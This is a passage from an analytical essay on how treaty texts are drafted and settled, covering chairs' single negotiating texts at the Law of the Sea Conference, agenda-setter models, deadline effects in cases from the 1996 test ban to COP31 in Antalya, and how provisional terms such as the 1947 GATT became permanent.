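The Conference's president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, attached a note calling the text a "procedural device". Earlier proposals kept their status, and any delegation could still propose amendments. According to the United Nations (1975) record of the plenary on 9 May, he told delegates that the texts were a basis for negotiation and not a subject for discussion. Delegates received the texts on the last day of the session, which left almost no time to discuss them.

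So the rival drafts survived legally, but the committees stopped working from them. Aguilar noted that the Geneva text for his committee no longer contained alternative solutions. At the next session his committee went through it article by article, and he wrote a revised version. A delegation that disliked an article now had to convince the chair as well as its opponents. The United Nations' anniversary article called the chairs' power "enormous" because delegations could not easily alter the text afterwards and the chairs largely decided whether to revise it.

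The seabed chapter shows how much the choice of starting text could matter. The chair of the working group on seabed mining first wrote a draft that largely followed the positions of developing countries. He then consulted privately and produced a revision, the "Pinto text", but it missed the deadline, so the earlier approach went into the single text. Stevenson and Oxman, who had both represented the United States in Geneva, thought the revision a promising basis for agreement. Their regret at its exclusion is no surprise, but the difference between the two drafts is easy to identify.

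The single text set up a 36-member council to supervise mining and reserved six seats for states with large investments, advanced technology or heavy mineral imports. Important decisions needed two thirds of the votes plus one. If all 36 members voted, that meant 25 votes, so 12 members could block a decision, and the six states would have needed six allies to do so. The Pinto text provided for nine industrialised members and a three-quarters majority. In a council of the same size, a decision would have needed 27 votes and 10 members could have blocked it, so the nine industrialised members would have needed only one ally.

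The choice of headquarters for the new seabed authority is a smaller example. The chair of the First Committee named Jamaica in the 1975 text because the Group of 77 favoured it. Malta and Fiji later offered to host the authority. Amerasinghe explained in the United Nations' *Memorandum by the President of the Conference on document A/CONF.62/WP.10* in 1977 that the text would keep Jamaica and mention the other two offers, although the Conference had not yet discussed the question. The authority is in Jamaica today. The Group of 77 might have secured that without the text, but Malta and Fiji had to displace a country the text already named.

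By 1977 the chairs were combining their texts into one document. Each chair made the final decision on his own committee's subjects, and where no negotiations had taken place, the existing wording stayed. In 1978 the Conference restricted the chairs further by barring any president or chair from introducing a change alone unless the plenary showed "widespread and substantial support" for it. This prevented chairs from making arbitrary changes, but it also made the wording they had already written harder to change. Opponents of a change no longer had to defend the existing clause on its merits if they could show that the change lacked that support.

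According to the United Nations record, an East German delegate, Goerner, said in the final debates of 1982 that most late amendments had failed because the great majority of states would not allow substantive changes. The Conference adopted the convention on 30 April by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, after the United States asked for a recorded vote.

The single text was only partly responsible for what lasted. The 12-mile territorial sea and the 200-mile economic zone were in the 1975 text and are in the convention, but they already had wide support, and the chair of the Second Committee drew on provisions that Evensen's group and others had worked out. Well-organised opponents could also win changes to the text. In 1976 Aguilar defended the Geneva wording on how neighbouring states should divide their waters and said that only certain delegations objected. They kept objecting, and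 in 1981 Koh replaced the wording with a much vaguer formula. The industrialised states won a guaranteed route for their companies to mine the seabed, where the first text had left access to the authority's discretion.

### Camp David, 1978

A single text is much easier to manage with two parties. In September 1978 US President Jimmy Carter brought Egyptian President Anwar Sadat and Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin to Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. Sadat opened with an Egyptian draft, which Begin rejected. They argued so bitterly that Carter soon stopped meeting them together, and his officials wrote an American draft that they took to each side separately.

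Fisher and Ury counted 23 drafts in 13 days at Camp David. One dispute was over a phrase in a UN resolution declaring it inadmissible to acquire territory by war. Begin would not accept the phrase in the body of the agreement, and Sadat would not give up the principle. The Americans removed the phrase from the main text and annexed the whole resolution.

Camp David produced two framework agreements, one of which led to a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel in March 1979. The method was only part of the reason, since Carter could also offer American aid and neither visiting leader wanted the blame for a failure. The other framework dealt with the West Bank and Gaza, but no Palestinian representatives took part in the drafting, and the later talks on Palestinian self-rule failed. Carter also left a freeze on new Israeli settlements out of the text, to be agreed by letter. He believed Begin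 had promised a freeze for as long as the self-rule talks lasted, but Begin said he had agreed to three months.

### What control of the draft is worth

The standard model of a drafter's power comes from a study of local budgets. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) considered an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants to spend as much as possible and proposes a budget to the voters. The voters can only approve or reject it, and if they reject it, a fallback budget fixed by law applies. Romer and Rosenthal showed that the official, whom they called the agenda setter, can get a larger budget when the fallback is worse for the voters.

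The same reasoning applies to a treaty if we place the possible outcomes on a line. Suppose states are negotiating how many inspections each must accept every year. The status quo is 2, and the drafter wants 12. The pivotal state, whose support decides whether there is a majority, wants 6 and prefers whichever of two numbers is closer to 6.

The status quo is four away from the pivotal state's ideal, so that state will accept any number from 2 to 10. (At exactly 10 it is indifferent and is assumed to vote yes.) A drafter who can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer will propose 10. If delegations can amend the text freely by majority vote, they will end up at 6, because a majority prefers 6 to any other number. Controlling the draft therefore gets the drafter four extra inspections.

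If the talks also include a state with a veto that wants 3, that state will accept only texts from 2 to 4, because the status quo is only one away from its ideal. The drafter must then settle for 4. Controlling the draft no longer helps the drafter, because a majority that could amend freely would move the text as close to 6 as the veto state allowed, which is also 4.

The result depends heavily on what happens if there is no deal:

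| Inspections under the status quo | Take-it-or-leave-it offer, no veto | Same offer, with the veto state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 (no change) |

Judging by the model, a drafter should have the most influence where a majority can adopt the text and everyone fears failure. Under consensus, the state most comfortable without a treaty limits the result, whoever drafts the text.

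Romer and Rosenthal assumed a single vote, a fallback that the setter cannot change, voters who decide independently, and a setter who knows exactly what they want. Treaty talks break all of these assumptions. A chair may not know where a government's limit lies, for example, and this uncertainty gives a sensible drafter reason to propose less. Suppose the drafter's ideal is 12, the fallback is 2, and the pivotal state's limit is equally likely to be 8 or 10. An offer of 10 has an even chance of being rejected, so the outcome is on average 6 away from the drafter's ideal. An offer of 8 is sure to be accepted and is only 4 away.

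Delegations also trade one issue for another, and they see more than one proposal. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a legislature in which the setter makes one proposal after another and adjusts each to the result of the last vote. The setter always gets her favourite outcome, even though the voters think ahead and can hold out for something better. This result requires a condition on preferences that holds when there are many possible policies, such as ways of dividing a sum of money. It applies better to a body that votes by majority than to a consensus conference, where a state with a veto can refuse any step that would leave it worse off in the end.

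The Law of the Sea Conference fell between the two extremes. Delegations could propose amendments, and the rules allowed a vote by a two-thirds majority once the Conference had decided that efforts at consensus were exhausted. The chairs could never make a true take-it-or-leave-it offer, but they had some of the same advantages because changing their text took effort.

### Brackets, definitions and stamina

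Most of a drafter's influence is less visible than a final offer. When drafters remove brackets from a text, they can choose between two policies and present the choice as tidying up. A delegation that doesn't compare the new version with the old one may not notice that its option is missing.

Definitions are just as useful. The Law of the Sea negotiators debated whether "geographically disadvantaged States" should be allowed to fish in their neighbours' economic zones. The answer depended on which states the phrase covered, and Amerasinghe's memorandum made its use in the text conditional on a later definition. In 1978 the delegates could not agree on a title for the subject because coastal states wanted it to refer to "certain developing coastal States", a narrower category. The Conference printed both titles and assured delegations that neither would prejudice their positions.

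The order of decisions can change the result even when nobody changes their mind. For example, three equally large blocs might be choosing among treaties A, B and C. The first bloc ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two blocs therefore prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A chair who knows these rankings can pick the winner by choosing which two treaties are compared first. If the chair starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If the chair starts with A against B, C is the final winner, and if the chair starts with A against C, B is.

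*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that, in a range of circumstances, controlling the agenda appears to be enough to control a group's decision. Delegates can resist by voting strategically, such as by voting against their preferred option early on to avoid a worse result later. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* argues that this protects them less than earlier theorists believed, because those theorists considered only one type of agenda and real committees use several. Consensus talks seldom hold such votes, but a chair can still take up an issue early, while delegations have concessions left to trade, or leave it until they have made their concessions on other issues.

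All of these powers grow when some delegations cannot keep up. In 1976 Aguilar's committee and its negotiating groups held 58 informal meetings on five sets of issues in about six weeks. Small consultative groups met as well, and there were two other main committees. A government with two or three delegates had to choose which meetings to miss. It couldn't read about them afterwards, because the committee met only informally and informal meetings had no records. Aguilar wrote his report partly to fill that gap, and stressed that it contained only his personal opinions.

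A large delegation can put a specialist in every group, compare drafts overnight, and keep fresh people in the room when others are exhausted. A small one may accept a clause because its only lawyer is asleep or in another meeting. Working in several languages adds to the difficulty. In 1975 the Conference had to ask for extra money for interpreters at informal consultations between sessions, at about $50,000 for the equivalent of eight weeks.

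Small delegations can defend themselves by pooling their work. The Group of 77 let one country follow a subject for many others, as Argentina, Mauritius and Pakistan did in Koh's final group. Koh also credited non-governmental organisations with bringing in independent experts and helping developing countries close the knowledge gap. Pooling works less well when members of a bloc disagree, as coastal and landlocked developing countries did about fish.

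### When the room rejects the chair's text

Chairs have good reason to restrain themselves, because they depend on delegations' trust. Aguilar declined to propose compromises in his small groups in 1976 because he thought that delegations should write them, and that a new paper from the chair might confuse the status of the existing single text. If all chairs behaved like this, their power over the draft would matter much less than the model predicts.

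At the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009, the official negotiators had two long texts full of brackets. Denmark, which hosted and chaired the conference, had quietly prepared a much shorter draft and shown it to selected governments. *The Guardian* published a leaked version on the second day. Many developing countries saw it as an attempt to weaken the Kyoto Protocol, the existing treaty that limited only rich countries' emissions, and to place new duties on poorer ones. Lumumba Di-Aping, the Sudanese diplomat who spoke for the Group of 77, condemned it. The Danish government replied that it was only an informal paper for consultation.

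The damage lasted into the second week, when the Danes prepared to present a compromise text. China, India, Brazil and others objected to a draft that the conference had not negotiated, and Denmark had to drop the plan. Leaders of fewer than 30 countries then wrote the Copenhagen Accord in the last day and night. Several states that had been left out, including Bolivia, Tuvalu and Venezuela, objected in the plenary, so the conference "took note" of the Accord instead of adopting it.

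This is evidence that a chair who overreaches can lose control of the draft. It is weaker evidence that overreach caused the failure, because the largest emitters would have disagreed about binding limits under any chair. Rejecting the Danish text also did not give small states more influence over the wording, because an even more exclusive group wrote the replacement.

A year later, in Cancún, the Mexican foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, also presented a chair's text on the final day. Her team had spent months consulting widely and had repeatedly promised that there was no hidden draft. Delegates gave her a standing ovation. Bolivia objected, but she declared the text adopted, saying that consensus did not give one country a veto. Mexico had also settled much of the wording in small groups, and delegations had only hours to read the result. But by then most of them had come to want a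 text from the chair, as the Law of the Sea delegates had when they asked for one in 1975. Denmark, by contrast, had written its draft before the Copenhagen conference opened.

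## What deadlines do to a negotiated text

The rush in Cancún came from the conference's closing date. Such a date can make governments settle disputes they have kept open for years. It also limits the time to check the wording. A government that can accept missing the date may get better terms than one that cannot.

### Dates that can move and dates that cannot

Sometimes the mandate sets the deadline, as in November 2026, when governments gave the experts on autonomous weapons two years. Sometimes the deadline is a summit or an anniversary. Nixon's visit to Moscow fixed the end of the SALT I talks, and an anniversary set the date for the Council of Europe's AI convention. An existing agreement may also be about to expire. The United States and Russia extended New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, two days before it would have lapsed in February 2021.

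Other deadlines come from outside the talks. The Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that created the WTO, ended on 15 December 1993 because US law gave President Clinton until then to notify Congress of an agreement. If he met that deadline, Congress would have to approve or reject the agreement without amending it.

The consequences of missing a deadline matter more than where the date comes from. The same trade negotiators had planned to finish in Brussels in December 1990. They could not agree on farm subsidies, so they went home and resumed later, which delayed the agreement by three years. By late 1993, missing the deadline was riskier because Congress had already extended the president's negotiating power twice, and nobody could count on a third extension.

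Some deadlines are easy to move. The ministers of the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, had to agree on a farm policy by the end of 1961. They stopped the clock at midnight on 31 December and went on negotiating until 14 January. Negotiators on Iran's nuclear programme also extended their deadlines more than once. Other deadlines are much firmer. If a government is about to lose an election, its successor may be unwilling to sign, so missing the date can end the chance of agreement. Negotiators often disagree about which kind of deadline they face, and some have reason to bluff about it.

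### Why agreements come late

*The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, 1988) brings together several experiments in which pairs of people negotiated anonymously through computer terminals. Each pair had roughly ten minutes to divide lottery tickets for cash prizes, and got nothing if they failed to agree. Varying the prizes and what each person knew about them changed the terms of the agreements but had much less effect on their timing. A large share of the agreements came in the last half-minute, many of them in the final seconds, although the pairs could have made the same deals minutes earlier.

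Negotiators probably wait until the deadline because whoever concedes first gives something up, while they lose nothing by waiting until time runs out. Lawyers behave in much the same way. In *Legal Negotiation and Settlement*, Williams (1983) found that in one sample of court cases, 70 percent settled in the last 30 days before the trial and 13 percent on the day itself. In economists' models of bargainers who hide how much they need a deal, worse prospects after the deadline lead to more agreements, and a larger share of those agreements come at the very end.

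When negotiators agree late, they have little time to work on the wording. If a conference still has 40 disputed passages on its last night and eight hours to settle them, delegates have an average of 12 minutes to bargain over each one, draft it, translate it and check it against the rest of the treaty.

Some negotiators also wait too long and get nothing. In an experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey in 2014 and 2015, 360 students bargained in pairs over how to divide a salary budget, exchanging offers and messages on a screen. The researchers first gave them a quiz, told each pair who had done better, and mentioned that the better performer used to get two thirds of the budget. One student could therefore appeal to precedent and the other to equality. The share of pairs that failed to agree was 4.5 percent with ten minutes to bargain, 31.4 percent with 90 seconds, and 38.1 percent with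 45 seconds.

Even the most hurried pairs made several offers, so slow typing does not explain these failures. Time pressure did more harm when a pair's first proposals were far apart. Pairs that agreed reached similar terms at each level of time pressure, although hurried pairs were less likely to split the money equally.

*Bargaining under Time Pressure in an Experimental Ultimatum Game* (Sutter, Kocher and Strauss, 2003) studied a game in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can only accept or reject the offer. People rejected about 60 percent of offers under time pressure and 20 percent without it, but the difference disappeared when they played repeatedly. Experience may therefore help diplomats working to a deadline. They also have weeks to negotiate and know each other, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often treaty talks will fail.

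### Whom a deadline helps

Suppose parties A and B are dividing 100. If the talks fail, A gets 40 and B gets 10. That adds up to 50, so an agreement creates a surplus of another 50. If A and B share the surplus equally, each gets 25 more than it would without a deal, so A gets 65 and B gets 35.

Now suppose that missing a certain date would lower B's no-deal outcome by another 10, to 0, perhaps because its government faces an election, and would not affect A's. The surplus rises to 60. Each party gets 30 more than its no-deal outcome, so A ends up with 70 and B with 30. B gets 5 less than it would without the deadline, even though the parties meet it.

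In general, A gets 65 plus half the difference between B's loss from missing the date and A's. If each would lose 10, the division stays at 65 and 35, although both have more to lose from failure. If both parties think there is an even chance of moving the date without loss, B's expected loss is only 5, and the division is 67.5 to 32.5. A deadline therefore helps the party that would lose less by missing it, and it helps less when people doubt that it will hold.

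All of this assumes that both parties know the numbers. A might wrongly believe that B will be left with nothing after the date, and make a final offer of 5. If B can still get 10 elsewhere, it will refuse, and together they will get 50 instead of 100.

Moore (2004) reports in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines* that negotiators misjudge whom a deadline hurts. Negotiators with a deadline think mainly about their own lack of time, so they expect the deadline to weaken them and keep it secret. But a final deadline ends the negotiation for the other side as well. An opponent who does not know about it will keep holding out as if there were plenty of time, and the negotiator with the deadline must then concede quickly or go without a deal. Moore found that negotiators gained from revealing the deadline, though they had not expected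 to.

*Tik tok tactics*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, distinguishes final deadlines from time costs. If the parties miss a final deadline, they all lose the agreement. Time costs, such as hotel bills, can fall mostly on one side. At a long conference, waiting costs less for a government with a permanent mission in the city than for one that has flown in two officials.

A later experiment, *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes*, reports that negotiators benefited from revealing their deadlines whether their alternatives to a deal were good or bad. This result needs more caution. Moore published an article on the same question with Francesca Gino in 2008, and he states that she collected and analysed the data for it. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators disclose who handled their data. Harvard University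 concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Moore wrote the 2004 article alone.

Treaty deadlines are usually public, so Moore's argument applies more to the dates that delegations keep private, such as when a minister has to fly home.

### The nuclear test ban, 1996

The Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that works by consensus, began negotiating a ban on all nuclear test explosions in January 1994. Its deadline came in May 1995, when the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made that treaty permanent and, as part of the package, agreed that the test-ban talks should finish no later than 1996. The UN General Assembly then asked for a text that states could sign by the start of its next session, in September 1996.

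At the beginning of 1996 the draft still contained more than a thousand brackets. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the negotiations that year, put forward a clean text of his own in late May and a revised one on 28 June. The revised text required 44 named states to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force. They were the states that had taken part in the Conference's work that year and had nuclear power or research reactors.

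China, Russia and the United Kingdom in particular did not want to be bound unless India, Israel and Pakistan were bound too. On 20 June, India announced that it would not sign the treaty as it stood, because the nuclear powers refused to commit to a timetable for disarmament. Eight days later, Ramaker's text listed India among the 44. India regarded this as an attempt to force it to join.

As the September date approached, Ramaker reopened almost none of the text. He made one important change in August, after the United States and China had agreed that an on-site inspection would need 30 of the 51 votes in the treaty's executive council. India then blocked the text in Geneva and refused to let the Conference send it to the General Assembly, so Australia submitted the same text directly to the Assembly. On 10 September the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions.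 India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it.

The move to New York took away India's veto over adoption. But the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still gave each of the 44 named states a veto over entry into force, and 30 years later it is not in force. India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but have not ratified it. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

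The supporters of the clause on the 44 states knew what it would do and wanted it, so haste did not produce it. The deadline mattered because it left no time to look for an alternative, such as a rule allowing the states that had ratified to bring the treaty into force without the others. China, Russia and the United Kingdom might still have refused such a rule in 1997. But if the negotiators had not finished in 1996, they might never have done so, since India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.

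### One verb in the Paris Agreement

The Paris climate conference was scheduled to end on Friday 11 December 2015. The French presidency released its final text the next day, and the plenary was due to adopt it that afternoon. American lawyers then noticed that Article 4 said developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead by setting economy-wide targets to cut emissions. American officials said earlier drafts had used "should".

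A legal duty of this kind would probably have required Senate approval, which President Obama had no prospect of getting. His Secretary of State, John Kerry, told the French that the United States could not accept the text.

The plenary started late while officials consulted. A member of the secretariat then read out a list of technical corrections, including the change from "shall" to "should", and explained that tired staff had made mistakes. A few moments later, Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, declared the agreement adopted. Nicaragua objected only after that. Because the official read out the corrections before the plenary adopted the text, nobody had to use the formal procedure for correcting a treaty.

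The explanation is plausible, because staff had been merging changes overnight. But only a small circle saw them assemble the final text, so outsiders could not tell whether the presidency was correcting a typing error or calling a late concession one. The United States also had enough lawyers to read every article within hours. If the wrong verb had harmed a country with only two delegates, they might have missed it and the plenary might have adopted it.

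### COP31 in Antalya

At COP31, the UN climate conference held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, governments negotiated the disputed "Antalya pact". It consisted of two cover decisions, which are political statements summing up a conference, and was not a treaty. But almost 200 governments had to adopt it by consensus before a deadline, so they faced much the same pressures as treaty negotiators.

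Turkey presided over the conference and an Australian minister, Chris Bowen, led the negotiations. They published an 18-page first draft on Monday 16 November, four days before the official end. The Straits Times' *First draft of COP31 deal signals tough negotiations to come* (2026) reports that the draft contained two passages on fossil fuels. One repeated the promise governments made in Dubai in 2023 of "transitioning away" from them, and the other called for a "phase out". Bowen admitted that some countries had already rejected parts of the draft.

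Delegations received no new drafts from Thursday until the last night, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026). That account is based partly on unnamed sources and was published by Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. Ainger, Usmani and colleagues report that the presidency showed delegations some wording behind closed doors. On Saturday evening, dozens of delegates crowded around the entrance to the presidency's offices until officials let them in to talk. The chair of the African Group of Negotiators said, "We have never seen this before."

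The presidency released a ten-page draft after 3 a.m. on Sunday and gave delegations about three hours to object or ask for changes, according to The New Indian Express. That is about 18 minutes a page if they spent none of the time consulting allies or ministers. It was the middle of the night in Brussels. The plenary did not open until early afternoon, so delegations had more time than promised, but they could not plan on it.

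Even journalists who read the overnight text disagreed about its contents. The New Indian Express reported a target for capturing and storing one billion tonnes of carbon, while Bloomberg reported that the presidency had removed specific targets for carbon capture. They may have read different versions. The presidency made more changes before the plenary, and each delegation had to work out for itself which ones mattered. ABC Color's *La COP31 lanza el texto final con ligeros cambios como última baza* (2026) reports that "accelerating" the use of carbon capture became "increasing" it, and that a new paragraph thanked previous conference presidents and listed their achievements.

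The pact failed in the plenary, where the EU, the United Kingdom, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected that the text did not mention fossil fuels. Neither cover decision was adopted, so the pact has no standing, as Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) notes. The talks had run almost 50 hours over time, and Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) calls the conference the longest in their history.

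Participants disagree about who caused the failure. Sources in the presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, but that the EU had then objected to provisions on trade. Chatterjee and Kung also blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) blames a small group of states for blocking any mention of fossil fuels. None of these accounts comes from a neutral party. They all describe a dispute that was already visible in the first draft, so three more hours of reading would probably not have saved the pact, although the late release did add to the distrust.

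The bargaining example helps to explain why neither side gave way. Without a pact, the EU still had the Dubai promise of 2023, and Saudi Arabia faced no new text against fossil fuels. Both could accept missing the deadline. African governments were in a weaker position. They left without the clear baseline they wanted for an earlier promise to triple climate adaptation funding, although the rejected draft did not contain one either.

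The conference's rules also reduced the consequences of failing to agree. Under a draft rule that the talks apply in practice, unfinished items go automatically onto the agenda of the next session, in Addis Ababa in November 2027. Governments could also adopt other decisions separately. The presidency counted 36 agreed agenda items, while Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* counts 46 decisions under three treaties.

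Overtime also affected who could take part. Delegates were already leaving on Saturday, and the organisers worried that too few would remain to pass anything. A delegation that cannot pay for new flights and two more hotel nights may miss the meeting that decides the text.

### Would anything close without a date?

Many diplomats would say that negotiators use whatever time they have and would never finish without a deadline. There is good evidence for this. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), which combined the results of earlier studies, found that high time pressure made negotiators more likely to concede, cooperate and reach agreement. The effect on their behaviour was stronger when the deadline was near or the negotiation was simple, and weaker when the opponent was inflexible.

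The pairs at Bilkent failed more often under pressure, perhaps because each student had a principle to defend. Governments also have principles to defend, and they answer to people at home. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* reports an experiment in which time pressure made people less competitive when they negotiated only for themselves, but more competitive when they had to answer to constituents. If this holds for diplomats, a deadline should work better when the talks are private.

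Peace talks provide evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Time to Agree* (2011), the political scientist Marco Pinfari compared several dozen negotiations over territorial conflicts, with and without strong time pressure. Agreements were generally broader and longer lasting when time pressure was low. Deadlines seemed to help mainly in fairly simple negotiations. This is only an association, and mediators may impose deadlines on talks that are already going badly, which would make deadlines look worse than they are.

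The later history of the Conference on Disarmament partly supports the diplomats' view. In 1995 it agreed on a mandate to negotiate a treaty that would stop the production of material for nuclear weapons, but set no deadline. It has still not negotiated that treaty, or concluded any other since the test ban. However, Pakistan has blocked the talks for years because it fears being left with a smaller stock than India, and a deadline would not remove that fear. The WTO's Doha Round, which began in 2001, had a deadline of 1 January 2005, but its members missed it and several later ones, and they never agreed on the full package.

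## How provisional terms become final

Negotiators who run out of time can also agree on provisional terms and plan to settle the final ones later. In October 1947, 23 governments finished a trade agreement that they expected to fold into a larger treaty soon. They and later members were still applying it provisionally in 1994. Hardening is the process by which provisional terms become final with little or no renegotiation.

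### What "provisional" can mean

Diplomats use "provisional" for three different things. One is wording that a drafting group accepts for now in an unfinished draft, which binds nobody. The group removes the brackets from a clause and moves on, but any delegation may reopen it until the plenary adopts the text.

An interim agreement is a finished text that is in effect only for a set period while the parties negotiate a fuller one. For example, the SALT I Interim Agreement froze missile launchers for five years.

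Provisional application concerns a finished treaty that still needs ratifications. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or they agree to it in some other way. The UN International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) builds on that article. The UN General Assembly has stressed that the practice is voluntary, but a state that chooses it takes on real obligations. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos for breaching the Energy Charter Treaty. Russia had signed but never ratified the treaty, and the tribunal held that Russia had been applying it provisionally. Russia fought the award in the Dutch courts for years.

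Under Article 25, a state can normally stop applying a treaty provisionally by telling the other states that it does not intend to join. When the International Law Commission discussed its guide, one member supported letting a state stop for any reason, though he recognised that this departed from the article. Governments can therefore legally leave provisional terms of all three kinds fairly easily, and the obstacles to leaving are mostly practical.

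### Why provisional terms harden

Reopening one clause invites demands to reopen others. If the delegations that won "shall" in the invented clause on AI training runs ask to restore fine-tuning, their opponents will ask for "should". Suppose 150 delegations have accepted a text and one of them reopens a clause. If each of the other 149 has only a 1 percent chance of responding with a new demand, the chance that at least one does is about 78 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.78). Real delegations do not decide independently, but the example shows why a chair may refuse even a sensible correction.

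A draft also changes what governments count as a loss. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted roughly twice as much money to part with it as others would pay to get one. Suppose a draft treaty provides for six inspections a year, and raising the number to eight would benefit state A by 3 points and harm state B by 2. A could win B over with a concession elsewhere that transfers 2.5 points to B. But if B has come to see six as the status quo, and feels losses twice as strongly as gains, the same change harms it by 4 points. A would have to give up more than it gains, so the number stays at six. Experienced traders show this effect much less, and the same may be true of diplomats, who trade concessions for a living, but most of the legislators and journalists who judge the result don't have that experience.

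Once provisional terms are in force, governments pass laws and hire inspectors to enforce them, and companies build their products and contracts around them. A company that has spent $10 million complying with an interim rule may then defend it, even if the company never liked the rule and a better one would save it $1 million a year. Switching would cost another $10 million, which would take ten years to recover.

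Officials also tire and change jobs. A delegate who remembers that a clause was a stopgap may not want to spend another week on it, and her successor will find nothing in the file to show that it was provisional. Turnover can also lead to a clause being reopened, since a new official has no stake in the old compromise and may want to start again.

Finally, drafters copy from earlier texts because wording that several governments' lawyers have already cleared saves time and is easy to defend. This is one reason why supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons value the elements that experts agreed on in September 2026. Negotiators sometimes try to prevent copying. The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six other powers, for example, includes a clause that its terms should not set a precedent for any other state. Such a clause can stop a lawyer from citing the agreement as evidence of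 a general rule, but drafters can still reuse its wording.

### What "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed" protects

This working rule lets a government withdraw a concession it got nothing for. That makes early offers safer, so negotiators can test combinations they would otherwise keep to themselves.

Once a government has shown that it could accept a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the others know roughly where its limit is, even if it later withdraws the offer. It may also have turned down other deals in the meantime. If it withdraws a concession on the last night of negotiations, it will probably get the blame for their collapse, so the right to withdraw is least useful when the text is nearly complete.

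The "nothing is agreed" rule also does not undo what governments have already done. In Geneva, Iran and six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) agreed on an interim nuclear plan, E3+3 and Iran's *Joint Plan of Action* (2013). A footnote allows for this by applying the rule to the final settlement and any steps in between, but not to the first step, the measures both sides were about to carry out.

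### Paris, 1919

When the Allies met in Paris in January 1919, they had not decided whether they were writing a final treaty or opening terms for negotiation. France had proposed that the victors first settle their terms for Germany and then hold a wider congress, as governments had done in 1814 and 1815. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Paris Peace Conference and its Consequences*, the other Allies disregarded this plan without adopting another.

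The commissions that drafted the terms assumed that talks with Germany would follow, so they asked for as much as possible to leave room for concessions. But their work exposed how much the Allies disagreed. The Allies remembered that the French diplomat Talleyrand had exploited such divisions after Napoleon's defeat, and they gradually and tacitly gave up on negotiating with Germany face to face. Nobody then removed the extra demands, and 1914-1918-online concludes that the original terms often entered the treaty unaltered. Harold Nicolson, a British diplomat at the conference, later wrote that if the drafters had known there would be no negotiations, "many of the less reasonable clauses" would never have gone in.

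The division of labour made this worse. The Council of Ten, the conference's first main forum, had set up 58 subcommittees, and each saw mainly its own part of the settlement. Hardly anyone read the whole treaty before the printers delivered it in early May, and several Allied officials were shocked by how harsh it looked as a whole.

The Allies gave the Germans the text on 7 May and accepted only written comments. Lloyd George, the British prime minister, now wanted several terms softened. President Wilson told his own delegation that he was tired of hearing the people who had insisted on these terms say that Germany might refuse to sign. The draft had given Upper Silesia to Poland, but in June the Allies made one important change and agreed to let the region's people vote on whether to belong to Germany or Poland. Most of the other terms stayed the same, and Germany, which could not resume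 the war, signed on 28 June.

Nicolson wrote with hindsight, and nobody can know which clauses real talks would have removed. Some demands were sincere. Lloyd George had just won an election in which voters came to expect huge German payments, and Clemenceau, the French prime minister, wanted Germany weak. The commissions' mistake does more to explain why the result was so unplanned than why it was so severe.

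Clemenceau gave up his demand to separate the Rhineland from Germany in return for promises from Britain and the United States to defend France against a German attack. The US Senate never approved the American promise, and the British one depended on it, so both lapsed. By then the treaty with Germany was final, and France could not take back its concession.

### The trade agreement of 1947

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began as part of a plan for an International Trade Organization. The negotiators in Geneva took most of its trade rules from the organization's draft charter, and expected the charter to replace them. They were in a hurry because the US president's power to cut tariffs without going back to Congress would run out in June 1948. *More GATT Negotiating History* (Santana, 2017) quotes a UN press release reporting nearly 1,000 scheduled meetings in a little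 over six months.

Many governments would have needed new laws to comply with every rule, and did not want to ask their parliaments twice, once for the agreement and again for the charter. They solved this with a short protocol, whose 1947 text the WTO publishes. The signatories committed to apply the agreement provisionally from 1 January 1948. They accepted Part I, which contained the tariff cuts, and Part III, which was mostly procedural, in full. They would apply Part II, which held most of the other trade rules, only as far as their existing laws allowed. Eight governments signed in time to start on 1 January. A government could withdraw with 60 days' notice.

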